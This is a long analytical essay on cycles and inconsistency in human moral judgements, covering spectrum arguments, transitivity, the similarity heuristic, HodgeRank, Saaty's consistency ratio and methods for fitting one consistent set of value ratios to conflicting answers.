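People may also change their other beliefs to match a judgement they are about to make. The psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell describe moral reasoning as a search for coherence, in which principles, feelings and beliefs about the facts influence one another until they support the same conclusion. Someone leaning towards saving a life instead of curing ten people of blindness may come to think that blindness is easier to live with than they had supposed. If a researcher then asks them how bad blindness is, their answer will fit the decision partly because the decision shaped it.

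Principles can shift in the same way. *The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) reports five studies in which people chose principles to suit the conclusions they preferred. In some, participants judged whether it was permissible to sacrifice one innocent man to save a larger number of people. Political liberals were more likely to say that consequences should decide when the victim had a stereotypically White American name. Few of them would defend treating the name as a moral reason, so this is a clear case of bias. A person's stated principle would also be a poor guide to the ratio they would use for the next victim.

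People can also correct mistakes because they want their judgements to be coherent. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, then judged them all again. At first, people gave different answers to the two cases in 62% of pairs. That figure overstates their inconsistency, because it includes differences of a single point on a six-point scale, and the average gap was only about one point.

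| How people saw the cases the second time | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved | Average reduction in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 38% | 23% |
| Side by side | 52% | 38% |
| Side by side, after assessing their own consistency | 51% | 48% |

Seeing the cases side by side helped people reduce their inconsistencies significantly more than seeing them separately again, with an effect size of 0.27. Also asking people to assess their own consistency made no statistically significant difference. Overall, people fully resolved 46% of their inconsistencies and left 30% unchanged, including some they had acknowledged.

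When someone removes an inconsistency after seeing both cases, noise or bias probably caused it, since they don't want to defend the difference. The inconsistencies people keep are harder to classify, because some people may see a moral difference that the researchers missed, while others may not care enough to change their answer. Asking for their reasons would help to separate these groups. Repeating the questions a few weeks later would show whether the corrected answers last.

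## Are cycles among moral judgements mistakes?

People may remain inconsistent after seeing all the cases because each of the conflicting judgements still seems right to them. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin think this happens with some cycles. Their main evidence is the spectrum argument, in which a chain of plausible comparisons between similar cases contradicts a plausible comparison of the first and last cases.

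### From torture to mosquito bites

In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) describes two questions he has put to thousands of people. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. The second is whether a very long life would be better with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which the person later forgets, or with sixteen bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that over 95% of people prefer the shorter pain, and that over 95% prefer the extra monthly bite however long the life lasts.

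A series that Rachels devised shows how these answers conflict. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, gives a version in which the duration doubles at each step:

| Life | Pain | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A | Excruciating agony | 1 year |
| B | Slightly less intense than A | 2 years |
| C | Slightly less intense than B | 4 years |
| ... | ... | ... |
| Y | Mild pain | 2²⁴ years (about 17 million) |
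| Z | Slightly milder than Y | 2²⁵ years (about 34 million) |

In a sequence of lives from A to Z, each life seems worse than the one before it, because its pain is only slightly milder but lasts twice as long. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on to Z, then A is better than Z by transitivity. But many people think Z is better than A, so their judgements form a cycle.

Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve found a gap in this reasoning. The steps might keep shrinking, so that the intensity falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.25 and so on without ever reaching a mild pain of 1. In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson replies that the argument works if every step is the same size, or if people can distinguish only a limited number of intensities.

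### What a fixed ratio implies

Suppose the badness of a pain is its intensity times its duration, and each step in the series cuts the intensity by 20% and doubles the duration. Each life is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times as bad as the one before. After 25 steps, a year of the pain is 1/265 as bad as a year of agony, but the pain lasts so long that Z is about 127,000 times as bad as A. At a fixed ratio of 265:1, more than 265 years of the mild pain would be worse than the year of agony.

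A different ratio would change the number of years but not the conclusion. If ratios multiply, the ratio between A's pain and Z's is the product of the 25 ratios between neighbours. If each of those is finite, so is their product, and Z's mild pain will be worse than A's if it lasts long enough.

Diminishing value doesn't avoid the conclusion either. If badness grew with the square root of duration, it would take about 70,000 years of the mild pain, instead of 265, to outweigh the agony. Avoiding the conclusion requires an upper limit on how bad the mild pain can be, however long it lasts.

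The same reasoning applies when many people suffer at once. Yudkowsky's version compares torturing one person for fifty years with an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. If the torture is as bad as a trillion specks, then a trillion and one specks are worse.

### Accepting that small harms outweigh torture

Some philosophers, including John Broome and Michael Huemer, accept this kind of conclusion and distrust our intuitions about very large numbers. Their distrust has some basis, since nobody can picture 34 million years, which is about a hundred times as long as our species has existed.

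But the puzzle also arises without such large numbers. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Toby Handfield describes a sequence of twelve experiences, starting with a month of excruciating torture, including food poisoning, flu, migraine, a sprained ankle and a bee sting, and ending with a mosquito bite that lasts a set number of years. The final judgement is only that a mosquito bite for that many years would be better than the month of torture, which is easier to trust than a claim about every possible duration.

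Temkin also argues from other cases. For example, most people think no number of strangers each enjoying one lick of a lollipop could make up for an innocent person suffering years of agony and a lonely death. He thinks we care about how benefits and harms affect each person's life as well as their total. Someone who uses fixed ratios has to treat the first concern as a mistake or give it a weight of its own.

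### Rejecting one of the steps

*Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* (Pummer, 2017) examines two ways to deny that every step makes things worse. One is to limit how much duration can matter. For example, the badness of n years of pain could be its intensity times n/(n + 1). Once a pain has lasted four years, no extension could make up for a 20% cut in intensity, so D would be better than C.

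Pummer finds such limits very implausible, and uses an example from Caspar Hare to explain why. Suppose you will die at once if a coin lands heads, but will suffer for a very long time and then die if it lands tails. Someone offers you a candy bar to eat before you die if the coin lands heads, on the condition that your suffering will last many times longer if it lands tails. If there is a limit to how much duration can add to the badness of suffering, and the original suffering is long enough to be close to it, the extra suffering adds almost nothing, so you should accept the offer for the sake of the candy bar.

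The other way is to say that a slight difference in intensity can outweigh any difference in duration. Knutsson (2016) finds it plausible that torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. But if the series has a finite number of steps, it must then include two neighbouring pains that people can barely tell apart, where some amount of one is worse than any amount of the other. Pummer calls this fanaticism about slight differences. A fixed ratio between those two pains would have to be infinite.

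Handfield still thinks the steps are the weakest part of the argument, because they require many judgements to all be true. If someone is 95% confident in each of the eleven steps in his series, and the chances of error are independent, they should be only 57% confident that all eleven are true.

*Reasoning with comparative moral judgements* defends the related idea that moral beliefs come in degrees. A person can think each of several judgements is probably true while being certain that they aren't all true, just as they can expect each lottery ticket to lose while knowing that one will win. The series from A to Z involves 26 judgements, including the comparison of A with Z. Someone who is sure that exactly one is false, but has no idea which, can be 96% confident in each. So a person can be firmly confident in every judgement and still accept transitivity.

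### Value that depends on the comparison

Rachels (1998) argued against transitivity outright. Temkin once did too, but now claims only that transitivity conflicts with judgements that are very hard to give up. He compares himself to a juggler who can't keep all the balls in the air and can't bear to drop any of them. In *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), Shelly Kagan agrees that the judgements conflict but is mostly inclined to keep transitivity.

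Temkin traces the conflict to two ways of thinking about value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. If every outcome has a number for its goodness, betterness must be transitive, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. On the Essentially Comparative View, the features that matter can depend on the alternative, which is a form of context dependence. We multiply intensity by duration when we compare A with B, because the pains are similar, but not when we compare A with Z, because one pain would ruin a large part of a life and the other would hardly affect it.

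One problem with this view is that we could no longer choose between several options by comparing two at a time. Temkin gives the example of a buyer choosing among seven cars, who test-drives two, discards the worse one and compares the better one with the next. If the buyer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, comparing A and B first leads to C, but comparing B and C first leads to A.

Nebel argues that spectrum cycles conflict with the principle that anything worse than something bad is itself bad, which is even harder to deny than transitivity. He adds three years of ecstasy to each life in the series and supposes that this makes A neutral overall. (Anyone who thinks three years is too little to offset the agony can add more.) B still seems worse than A, C worse than B, and so on. D, which contains eight years of severe pain, is bad overall. By the principle, E and every later life, including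 Z, are bad too. But A still seems worse than Z, so A must also be bad, which contradicts the supposition that it is neutral.

This argument doesn't depend on transitivity, so rejecting transitivity doesn't answer it. Someone who accepts all the judgements in the cycle has to say that a life that isn't bad is worse than a bad one.

Pummer also reaches the unwelcome conclusion without assuming transitivity. Four years of torture are worse than two. Suppose that whenever a pain is worse than two years of torture, so is a slightly milder pain that lasts long enough. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that enough years of a sore hangnail are worse than two years of torture. Temkin could reply that duration may matter when we compare two pains of similar intensity but not when we compare the milder one with torture. Pummer's argument is therefore more persuasive to people who haven't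 already accepted the Essentially Comparative View.

### Cycles among unchanging values

Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, points out that cycles can arise even if nothing's value depends on the comparison. Suppose a town scores three policies on three values, and the scores never change:

| Policy | Health | Freedom | Knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
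| R | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

If the town prefers whichever policy wins on more values, it prefers P to Q because of health and freedom, Q to R because of health and knowledge, and R to P because of freedom and knowledge. These preferences form a cycle, although the three policies have equal totals. The same pattern can occur when three people vote on three options.

Muñoz doesn't recommend this rule, because it ignores the size of each difference. If P's health score rose from 3 to a million, R would still beat P. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several rankings, including majority rule, can meet a few modest conditions and always produce a transitive ranking. Walasek and Brown (2023) note that if people have no universal scale of value, his theorem severely limits how rational their individual decisions can be. Fixed ratios would avoid the problem by putting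 all three values on one scale, but this assumes that such a scale exists.

Temkin once had to choose between no fireplace, one that cost $800 and a more comfortable one that cost $1,100. The cheaper fireplace seemed worth $800, and the extra comfort of the other seemed worth another $300, but $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any fireplace. Muñoz suggests a more plausible rule that fits this choice, in which price decides when the difference in price is large and comfort can decide when it is small. Each option's price and comfort stay the same in every comparison.

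A similar rule produces the cycle from A to Z. If two pains differ greatly in intensity, the milder one is better, and otherwise the one with the smaller total is better. Because the rule can have a sharp cut-off, vagueness isn't needed to explain the cycle. This counts against Nebel's tentative suggestion that spectrum arguments are versions of the puzzle of the heap. *Intransitive Ethics* also rejects that suggestion. Muñoz admits that some philosophers would see no real difference between his account and Temkin's when both lead to the same comparisons.

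Someone who follows either rule can know exactly how much health, freedom or comfort each option offers and still have no fixed ratios, because no set of weights can reproduce a cycle.

### Handfield's reply to Temkin

Even if an option's value depends on what it is compared with, "better than" may still be transitive. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, points out that "A is better than B" would then be incomplete until we specified which options were available. Temkin's cycles combine judgements from different situations, such as one where only A and B are available and another where only B and C are, so they don't show a cycle when all the options are available at once. Similarly, in the context model, we can multiply ratios only if they come from the same context.

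Handfield thinks transitivity within a fixed set of options is what matters for choice, because it guarantees that at least one option is no worse than any other. If a cycle runs through every option, every option a person could pick is worse than some other option. If the person concludes that every choice is equally rational, then picking the torture is as rational as picking anything else.

His proposal also has a drawback, because adding an option could reverse the ranking of two others. Comparing cars two at a time would still be unreliable. Someone who could choose any of the 26 lives would still have to give up at least one judgement that seems right. Handfield suggests that some options may be unranked, since many philosophers already accept incomparable values and very few accept cycles.

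### The similarity heuristic

Voorhoeve argues that we shouldn't trust the judgements that produce these cycles, because they may come from a mental shortcut. Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, describe the shortcut, which is the one Tversky expected some people to use with his gambles. If two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people ignore the similar one. Suppose an employer scores three job applicants for intelligence and experience:

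| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

If candidates who differ by 1 count as similar in intelligence, the employer ignores intelligence when comparing X with Y or Y with Z, and so prefers X to Y and Y to Z for their greater experience. X and Z differ clearly in both intelligence and experience. If intelligence decides such cases, the employer prefers Z to X, which completes a cycle.

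In the pain series, neighbouring lives have similar intensities of pain but very different durations, so people focus on duration. The first and last lives, A and Z, differ greatly in both, and people give more weight to intensity. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity*, concludes that we should be suspicious of these judgements.

An example from the philosopher Warren Quinn shows how the shortcut can go wrong. Alice wears a device that gives her electric shocks, and she receives $10,000 each time she turns it up by one of 1,000 tiny steps. She can never turn it down. Each increase in pain seems trivial compared with $10,000, but at the top setting she would return all the money to be free of the pain. If the harms from each increase add up, and the total is worse for her than losing $10 million, at least one increase must be worse than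 losing $10,000. Ignoring every small increase is a mistake she would want to correct.

Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace (2018), in *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, tested the shortcut on moral choices. They asked people, mostly students, which group of patients a health service should restore to full health. Each patient's health had a score from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Three of the groups were:

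| Group | Health before treatment | Gain per patient | Patients | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 27 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.13 | 19 | 2.47 |

Treating B instead of A does more good in total and helps people who are worse off, so every standard theory of distributive justice favours it. Yet 58% of the 79 participants included in the analysis chose A over B at least two times out of three, and 54% chose B over C. Only 42% chose A over C, a pair whose gains differ more.

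This is good evidence that the shortcut affects moral judgement, but it doesn't show that the steps in the pain series are mistaken. Although the shortcut led people to do less good in the experiment, in the pain series it gives the same answer as multiplying intensity by duration, since a pain that is 20% milder and lasts twice as long is 1.6 times as bad.

The shortcut could also explain the opposite intuition, that no number of dust specks is as bad as torture. Voorhoeve and colleagues discuss a survey in which a majority of senior Canadian health professionals preferred giving 500 cancer patients twenty more years each to giving 10,000 patients one more year each, although both add 10,000 years of life. People may ignore the single year because a life with it looks similar to a life without it, and lives with and without one more dust speck look even more similar.

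In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) recommends giving less weight to the intuitions most prone to bias. In the dust specks case, the same bias may affect both conflicting intuitions.

### Can noise explain the cycles?

In *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, Hanson argues that we should expect apparent cycles among moral judgements even if moral truth is transitive, because moral intuitions vary greatly with the person, the culture and the wording of the question. His argument doesn't depend on any particular bias. He compares moral intuition to watching the sky. If one person in a million wrongly thinks they see an alien spaceship, and one in a billion really sees one, reports of sightings will tell us almost nothing about spaceships. Hanson adds that errors account well for the cycles that appear when people compare random foods, films or charities. A commenter asked for a study supporting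 this, but the page doesn't give one.

If cycles came from random errors, different people should make different ones, but spectrum arguments lead many people into the same cycle. If over 95% of an audience gives each of Temkin's two answers, at least 90% must give both. Someone with a transitive ranking can complete a particular cycle only by getting at least one comparison wrong, so if people get each comparison right at least half of the time, at most half of them should complete that cycle. Random error therefore can't explain Temkin's figures, although these are informal estimates. His question about neighbouring pains is also general, so some people who agree in general might reject a particular step.

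The health care experiment gives firmer evidence. Of the 79 participants, 47 made no cycles, 28 made cycles that the similarity shortcut predicts, and 4 made other cycles. If the two kinds of cycle were equally likely, the chance of a split at least this uneven in the predicted direction would be about 1 in 100,000.

Errors could produce one kind of cycle more often than the other, but that doesn't make Hanson's explanation work. Someone who ranks C above B above A, and errs only when comparing A with C, produces the opposite of the predicted cycle. Most participants favoured C over A, so a uniform error rate should have made the opposite cycle more common. Errors could produce the observed pattern if they were much more frequent in comparisons between neighbouring options. But participants most often explained those choices by saying that the health gains were similar, which suggests that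 they were following a rule.

Hanson's point about random options is also weak evidence about spectrum cases, because philosophers choose these cases to bring two considerations into conflict. People could choose transitively between most foods or charities and still have cycles in a few special cases. Butler and a colleague found evidence of cycles in non-moral choices. In *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, Butler (2020) reports that Birnbaum's method for separating errors from true preferences generally supported this evidence.

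Hanson could reply that mistakes can be systematic, since nearly everyone sees the same optical illusions. He would be right, and the similarity shortcut may be such a mistake. But he would then have to show that the shortcut misleads people in spectrum cases, and the amount of noise in moral judgement wouldn't help to show that. Even if a cycle is a mistake, it still belongs in a description of how people judge. If someone keeps all the answers that form a cycle after reflection, no set of fixed ratios can summarise them.

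### Comparisons with no answer

In Marginal Revolution's *Rethinking the Good, by Larry Temkin* (2012), the economist Tyler Cowen accepts much of Temkin's criticism but does not embrace cycles. He thinks we can make some broad comparisons between whole situations, but many narrower comparisons have no right answer. He calls a ranking "a luxury, occasionally available". He also thinks the numbers in these puzzles, such as how much well-being each person has, may not exist until we derive them from our intuitions about the whole.

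Cowen's view rules out a complete set of exact ratios as well as the cycles, and it would explain why people struggle with some comparisons however long they think. But one unranked pair of neighbours isn't enough to remove the conflict. Suppose that L and M are the only neighbouring lives in the series from A to Z with no ranking. M is better than N, N is better than O, and so on to Z. Z is better than A, A is better than B, and so on to L. By transitivity, M is better than L, which contradicts the assumption that they have no ranking.

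At least two of the steps must therefore have no answer, even though each seems clear on its own. In Handfield's series, these are most likely the steps where the kind of discomfort changes, such as from flu to a longer migraine and from migraine to an even longer sprained ankle.

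## Fitting one set of ratios to inconsistent judgements

A hospital board may need one set of ratios even if its members' judgements conflict. The trader with conflicting rates could have made them consistent by changing any one rate. A common alternative is to change all of them a little, by calculating the consistent ratios closest to the stated ones.

### The closest consistent scale

Suppose someone says that A is worth twice as much as B, B is worth 10 times as much as C, and A is worth 100 times as much as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 20 times as much as C, which is one fifth of the direct answer.

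The app that Sempere tried out on six researchers collects answers of this kind. It works outwards from a reference item, multiplying ratios along chains of comparisons. If C is the reference, one chain makes A worth 20 and another makes it worth 100. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, proposes a method that uses every answer at once. It treats each stated ratio as the true ratio of two values multiplied by a random error. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference between two scores:

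log(stated ratio of A to B) = score of A − score of B + error

Least squares then finds the scores that minimise the sum of the squared errors. Using logarithms also means that it doesn't matter whether we ask for the ratio of A to B or of B to A. The ordinary average of 20 and 100 is 60, but the average of 1/20 and 1/100 is about 1/33. Averaging the logarithms gives about 45 for the first pair and about 1/45 for the second, so the two results agree.

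If someone has compared every pair once, each item's fitted value is the geometric mean of its ratios to all the items, including its ratio of 1 to itself:

- A: ∛(1 × 2 × 100) ≈ 5.85
- B: ∛(1/2 × 1 × 10) ≈ 1.71
- C: ∛(1/100 × 1/10 × 1) = 0.1

If C is worth 1, B is worth 17.1 and A is worth 58.5, so A is worth about 3.4 times as much as B. The fit divides the disagreement equally among the three answers, so each fitted ratio differs from the stated one by a factor of 1.71, the cube root of 5.

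Csató and Bozóki describe another way to reach the same result. Any two answers are enough to link all three items, so we can leave out each answer in turn and average the three resulting scales.

| Answer ignored | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| B to C | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| A to B | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Geometric mean | 3.4 | 17.1 | 58.5 |

### Where the fit can mislead

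Treating every answer alike is reasonable only if none is much less reliable than the others. When Moss fitted the six researchers' answers, the typical error for five of the researchers was a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. For Gavin Leech it was a factor of 9, but removing four of Leech's answers reduced it to 2.4.

Least squares gives such stray answers a lot of influence. Suppose someone compares four items in pairs, and five of the six answers agree perfectly, but the sixth makes the ratio of A to B 16 times too large. The fitted ratio of A to B will be 4 times too large, and A will also seem twice as valuable as it should compared with C and D. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) discusses minimising the absolute errors instead of their squares. In this example, that would correct the stray answer and leave the other five unchanged. It wouldn't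 help with the original three answers, because correcting any one of them by a factor of 5 gives the same total error as dividing the correction among them.

A fitted scale can also reverse a judgement. If someone says that A is worth 1.2 times as much as B, B is worth 6 times as much as C, and A is worth only twice as much as C, their answers consistently rank A first, B second and C third. But the fit makes B worth nearly 1.3 times as much as A. Csató and Bozóki show that reversals can happen even when every preferred item is judged better by the same ratio and the answers contain no cycle, although this takes at least seven items. They point out that people may be unwilling to accept weights that contradict their judgements.

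Cycles cause a different problem. If someone says that A is worth 3 times as much as B, B 3 times as much as C, and C 3 times as much as A, the fit makes all three equal, which contradicts every answer. We could look for the closest ranking instead, but reversing any one of the three judgements gives a consistent ranking, so three rankings are equally close. As *turning some inconsistent preferences into consistent ones* notes, the closest ranking often isn't unique.

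### Measuring what is left over

The errors that remain after fitting show how well a single scale describes the answers. Jiang and colleagues split a set of comparisons into a consistent part and a cyclic part, a method known as HodgeRank. In the example, each stated ratio is the product of the two parts:

| Comparison | Stated ratio | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 3.42 | 0.585 |
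| B to C | 10 | 17.1 | 0.585 |
| C to A | 0.01 | 0.0171 | 0.585 |

The consistent ratios multiply to 1 around the triangle, while the cyclic ratios multiply to 1/5, the same product as the original judgements. Jiang and colleagues compare this to currency trading, where a single set of prices exists only if nobody can profit by trading in a circle.

We can judge how serious the disagreement is by squaring the logarithms of the stated ratios, adding up the squares, and finding what share of the total comes from the cyclic part. Here the share is only 3%, because the three items differ so much in value. If the stated ratios had been 1, 1 and 5, with the same factor of 5 in disagreement, the share would have been a third. Random answers about three items would also give a third on average, so in that case we would learn very little from the scale.

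With sixteen values, 105 of the 120 comparisons are redundant, so the cyclic part would make up seven-eighths of the total if the answers were random.

A cyclic part doesn't always produce a cycle in the ranking. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) gives an example with three items. If the fitted ratios are 2, 2 and 4, the answers form a cycle only when the cyclic part changes each ratio by a factor of more than 4. With a smaller factor, the ranking is transitive, but the first two ratios still don't multiply to give the third.

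Jiang and colleagues also distinguish local inconsistency, within triangles of comparisons, from inconsistency around longer loops. Diners might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Their ranking would then be reliable between the groups but not within them. Similarly, people might be sure that saving a life matters more than curing any minor illness but be inconsistent about which minor illnesses matter most.

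Jiang and colleagues stress that the cyclic part need not be noise, since even one person can have cyclic preferences if they use several criteria. The town that chose whichever policy won on more values was an example. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, develop tests of whether a single scale fits a set of comparisons. They note that researchers rarely check this, and they found substantial, previously unrecognised intransitivity in real data.

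### Saaty's consistency ratio

The most widely used measure of inconsistency is Saaty's consistency ratio, which compares a person's answers with random ones. For three items, we multiply the ratios of the two steps, divide by the direct ratio and take the cube root, which gives a number d. The consistency index is then:

(d + 1/d − 2) / 2

In the example, d is the cube root of 20/100, or 0.585, and the index is 0.147. Obata and Shiraishi give 0.58 as the average index for random answers about three items, so the consistency ratio is 0.147/0.58, or about 0.25. Saaty (2013), in *On the Measurement of Intangibles*, recommends a ratio below 0.05 for three items and no more than about 0.10 for five or more. The example is well over the limit, but the comparison is a little unfair because the random answers come from Saaty's scale, which stops at 9. Random answers that could go up to 100 would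 conflict more and so lower the ratio.

Obata and Shiraishi report that the usual limit of 0.10 had no theoretical basis, and that it's unclear whether it means the same thing for different numbers of items. Saaty argues that some inconsistency should be allowed because people need it to learn. If their judgements always had to agree, nothing new could change them.

A low consistency ratio also doesn't mean that the remaining errors are random. With three items, the direct answer can be up to about twice the product of the two steps under Saaty's limit. In Baron and Ubel's experiment on health conditions, the direct ratio was on average about 1.5 times the product. Someone with that discrepancy would have a consistency ratio of 0.016, well within the limit, even if they erred in the same direction every time.

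When the ratio is too high, Saaty finds the answer that conflicts most with the others, calculates the value that would fit them best, and asks the person whether they would move towards it. If they refuse, he tries the next answer. If they won't change any, he recommends postponing the decision until they understand the question better.

The suggested change can be large. In Saaty's example of a family buying a house, the family first says that the neighbourhood is 6 times as important as the general condition of the house. The procedure suggests a ratio of about 1/2, so the family would have to agree that the condition matters more. Asking the family to reconsider is better than changing the answer automatically, because they may have had a reason for it. But people who know which answer the method favours may accept it without being persuaded.

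Moss, by contrast, advises against aiming for consistency at all. Someone who remembers earlier answers and calculates the next one from them adds no new information, and their errors are no longer independent. For fitting a scale, it's better to collect separate answers and reconcile them by calculation. Saaty's procedure is more useful afterwards, to find out whether the person accepts the result.

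### Preferences as arrows on a map

Fitting a scale to stated ratios assumes that the ratios stay the same whatever the amounts. In *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent*, MichaelA and JustinShovelain (2020) remove cycles without that assumption. They imagine a map whose axes are two goods, such as wealth and security. An arrow at each point shows which change a person would most like from there and how strongly they want it.

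Each arrow's direction gives the value ratio at that point. If the ratio were fixed, all the arrows would be parallel. If the person's values followed the earlier formula √x + √y, the arrows would turn as the amounts changed, but they would all still point uphill on one landscape whose height is the person's utility. If the arrows lead around in a circle, no such landscape exists, because someone following them would climb the whole way and return to the starting point.

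The post suggests splitting off the circular part, called the curl, and keeping the rest as the person's consistent preferences. This is the continuous version of what HodgeRank does with a list of comparisons. The post doesn't carry out the calculation, and it acknowledges that many maps could fit the few preferences we observe.

In a comment, Linda Linsefors objected that removing the curl is sometimes wrong. A person can reasonably want to travel in a circle if each point is a state of the world, like the airline passenger on a round trip, but a circular preference is inconsistent and should be removed if each point is a whole history of the world. Linsefors also described caring only about personal happiness when sad, and about truth and other people when happy. Combining arrows from both moods in one map might create a circle that neither mood has by itself, and removing it could produce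 values that Linsefors never holds.

### Letting the person's own standards decide

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong first imagined adding up a person's preferences with constant weights, and later considered a formula with strongly diminishing returns. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, he argues that we shouldn't choose the formula in advance. He suggests that an AI should instead decide how much to smooth by copying how the person actually trades off their preferences.

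To do this, the AI would model what the person would choose in many situations, including ones where some of their preferences were much more or less satisfied than they are now. This would give an exchange rate between any two preferences in each situation. The AI would then look for a formula that covers all the situations, smoothing out much of the noise but keeping the general trends.

The formula would also have to respect the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone might want to follow a universal moral principle even in extreme cases where it conflicts with their moral urges. Armstrong expects meta-preferences to matter most in distant situations, such as those involving the very large populations discussed in population ethics.

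Armstrong's formula would not normally contain fixed ratios, because the exchange rate could depend on the situation and on how satisfied each preference already was. It is closer to the context model, but the person's own standards also help determine which variations to keep. This is an advantage over least squares, which makes the smallest change to the answers whether or not the person would approve of it.

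But people differ in how much smoothing they would want. Of the two imaginary thinkers who disagreed about pushing a man to his death, B would want the AI to smooth a great deal, while C would want it to leave most of her particular judgements alone. Armstrong also assumes there is an acceptable way to predict preferences in distant situations. He gives no test for telling noise from a trend, though asking about the same situation more than once would help.

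### Keeping the uncertainty

Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) proposes using relative value functions instead of a single list of numbers. A relative value function is a computer program that takes any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values.

Suppose we estimate that giving an average person $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life, and that giving them $5 is worth between 0.005 and 500 minutes. From these two ranges alone, there seems to be about a one in three chance that $1 is worth more than $5. This is absurd, because $5 is worth about five times as much as $1, whatever a dollar turns out to be worth. Listing the two ranges separately loses this connection. A relative value function keeps it, so it can give a precise ratio for $5 and $1 and a very uncertain one for $5 and a small risk of death.

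Relative value functions preserve uncertainty but not necessarily inconsistency. In QURI's example program, each item has an uncertain value, and the function divides one value by another. Whatever the values turn out to be, the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C equals the ratio of A to C. The person who gave the answers 2, 10 and 100 would therefore still have to reconcile them before writing the program. In principle, someone could write a function whose ratios don't multiply this way. A commenter suggested that each column in a table of such ratios could represent a different context. "The value of $5" might bring to mind $5 for oneself in one comparison and $5 for someone very poor in another.

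The method has practical limits too. When one of the items might be worth nothing or do harm, a single ratio doesn't work well, and QURI recommends keeping the two values separate. People also need programming skills to write these functions.

### When smoothing helps and when it loses information

Smoothing out inconsistencies is justified when a person has one set of ratios and makes independent errors in stating them. If they compare each pair of sixteen values once, the fit reduces the typical error in the logarithm of a ratio to about 35% of the error in a single answer. If their answers are typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, the fitted ratios would typically be wrong by a factor of less than 1.4.

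If people err in the same direction each time, the fitted ratios can be consistent and still badly wrong. The earlier model of compressed answers turned true ratios of 4, 25 and 100 into stated ratios of 4, 10 and 20. Least squares changes these to about 3.2, 7.9 and 25. The first two now multiply to give the third, but the third is only a quarter of its true value. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that standard models assume independent answers, and that modelling the dependence between answers is more realistic and allows all the items to be ranked even if some comparisons are systematically intransitive.

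Smoothing also loses information if the weights depend on context. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about who should receive a kidney, in which two participants said that a patient's child dependents matter only if the children are young or the patient is. Suppose that having a child dependent makes a young patient's claim 4 times as strong but makes no difference to an old patient's. A scale fitted to equal numbers of both cases would give a ratio of 2 for everybody, which is too low for young patients and too high for old ones, and collecting more answers would not correct it.

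Another participant gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were otherwise similar, which resembles the similarity shortcut. A constant weight for waiting time would hide this person's rule.

Fitting one set of ratios also hides refusals to compare. Suppose someone values a life at 10 cures of blindness and a cure at $50,000, but refuses to compare a life with money. The fit ignores the missing answer, and the resulting ratios imply that a life is worth $500,000. That figure follows from the person's other answers, but it doesn't show that they objected to the question.

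The fit can also hide that someone accepts several rankings or sets of weights. The person we considered earlier could value a life at 5 cases of blindness and a case of blindness at 40 broken legs, or use ratios of 20 and 15 instead. If they use each set half of the time, the fitted ratios are 10 and about 24.5, so a life is worth about 245 broken legs. Each set is consistent, so their average is too, and it contains no inconsistency that would reveal the two sets. An institution might still choose these ratios as a compromise, but they don't show how wide the person's range is. Averaging can even turn opposite cycles into a tie, as in the earlier example of pooled answers.

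### A fair contest between the models

We can test whether fixed or context-dependent ratios describe a person better by comparing how accurately each predicts new judgements. A context-dependent model with more weights will nearly always fit the original answers better, so a better fit to those answers is only weak evidence for it.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses kidney allocation choices that Boerstler and colleagues collected by giving people 60 pairs of patients a day for 10 days. In one of the two studies, the patients differed in four ways: their number of dependents, the decades of life they would gain, how much they drank and how many crimes they had committed. Each feature had three levels, giving 81 possible patients and 3,240 possible pairs. Someone who completed every session would have seen fewer than a fifth of these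 pairs, leaving many new ones for a test.

Researchers could fit three models to each person's first seven days:

- A fixed-ratio model gives each feature one constant weight.
- A diminishing-returns model lets each further decade of life add less than the one before.
- A context model lets one feature change the weight of another, in ways that the researchers specify before they see the answers.

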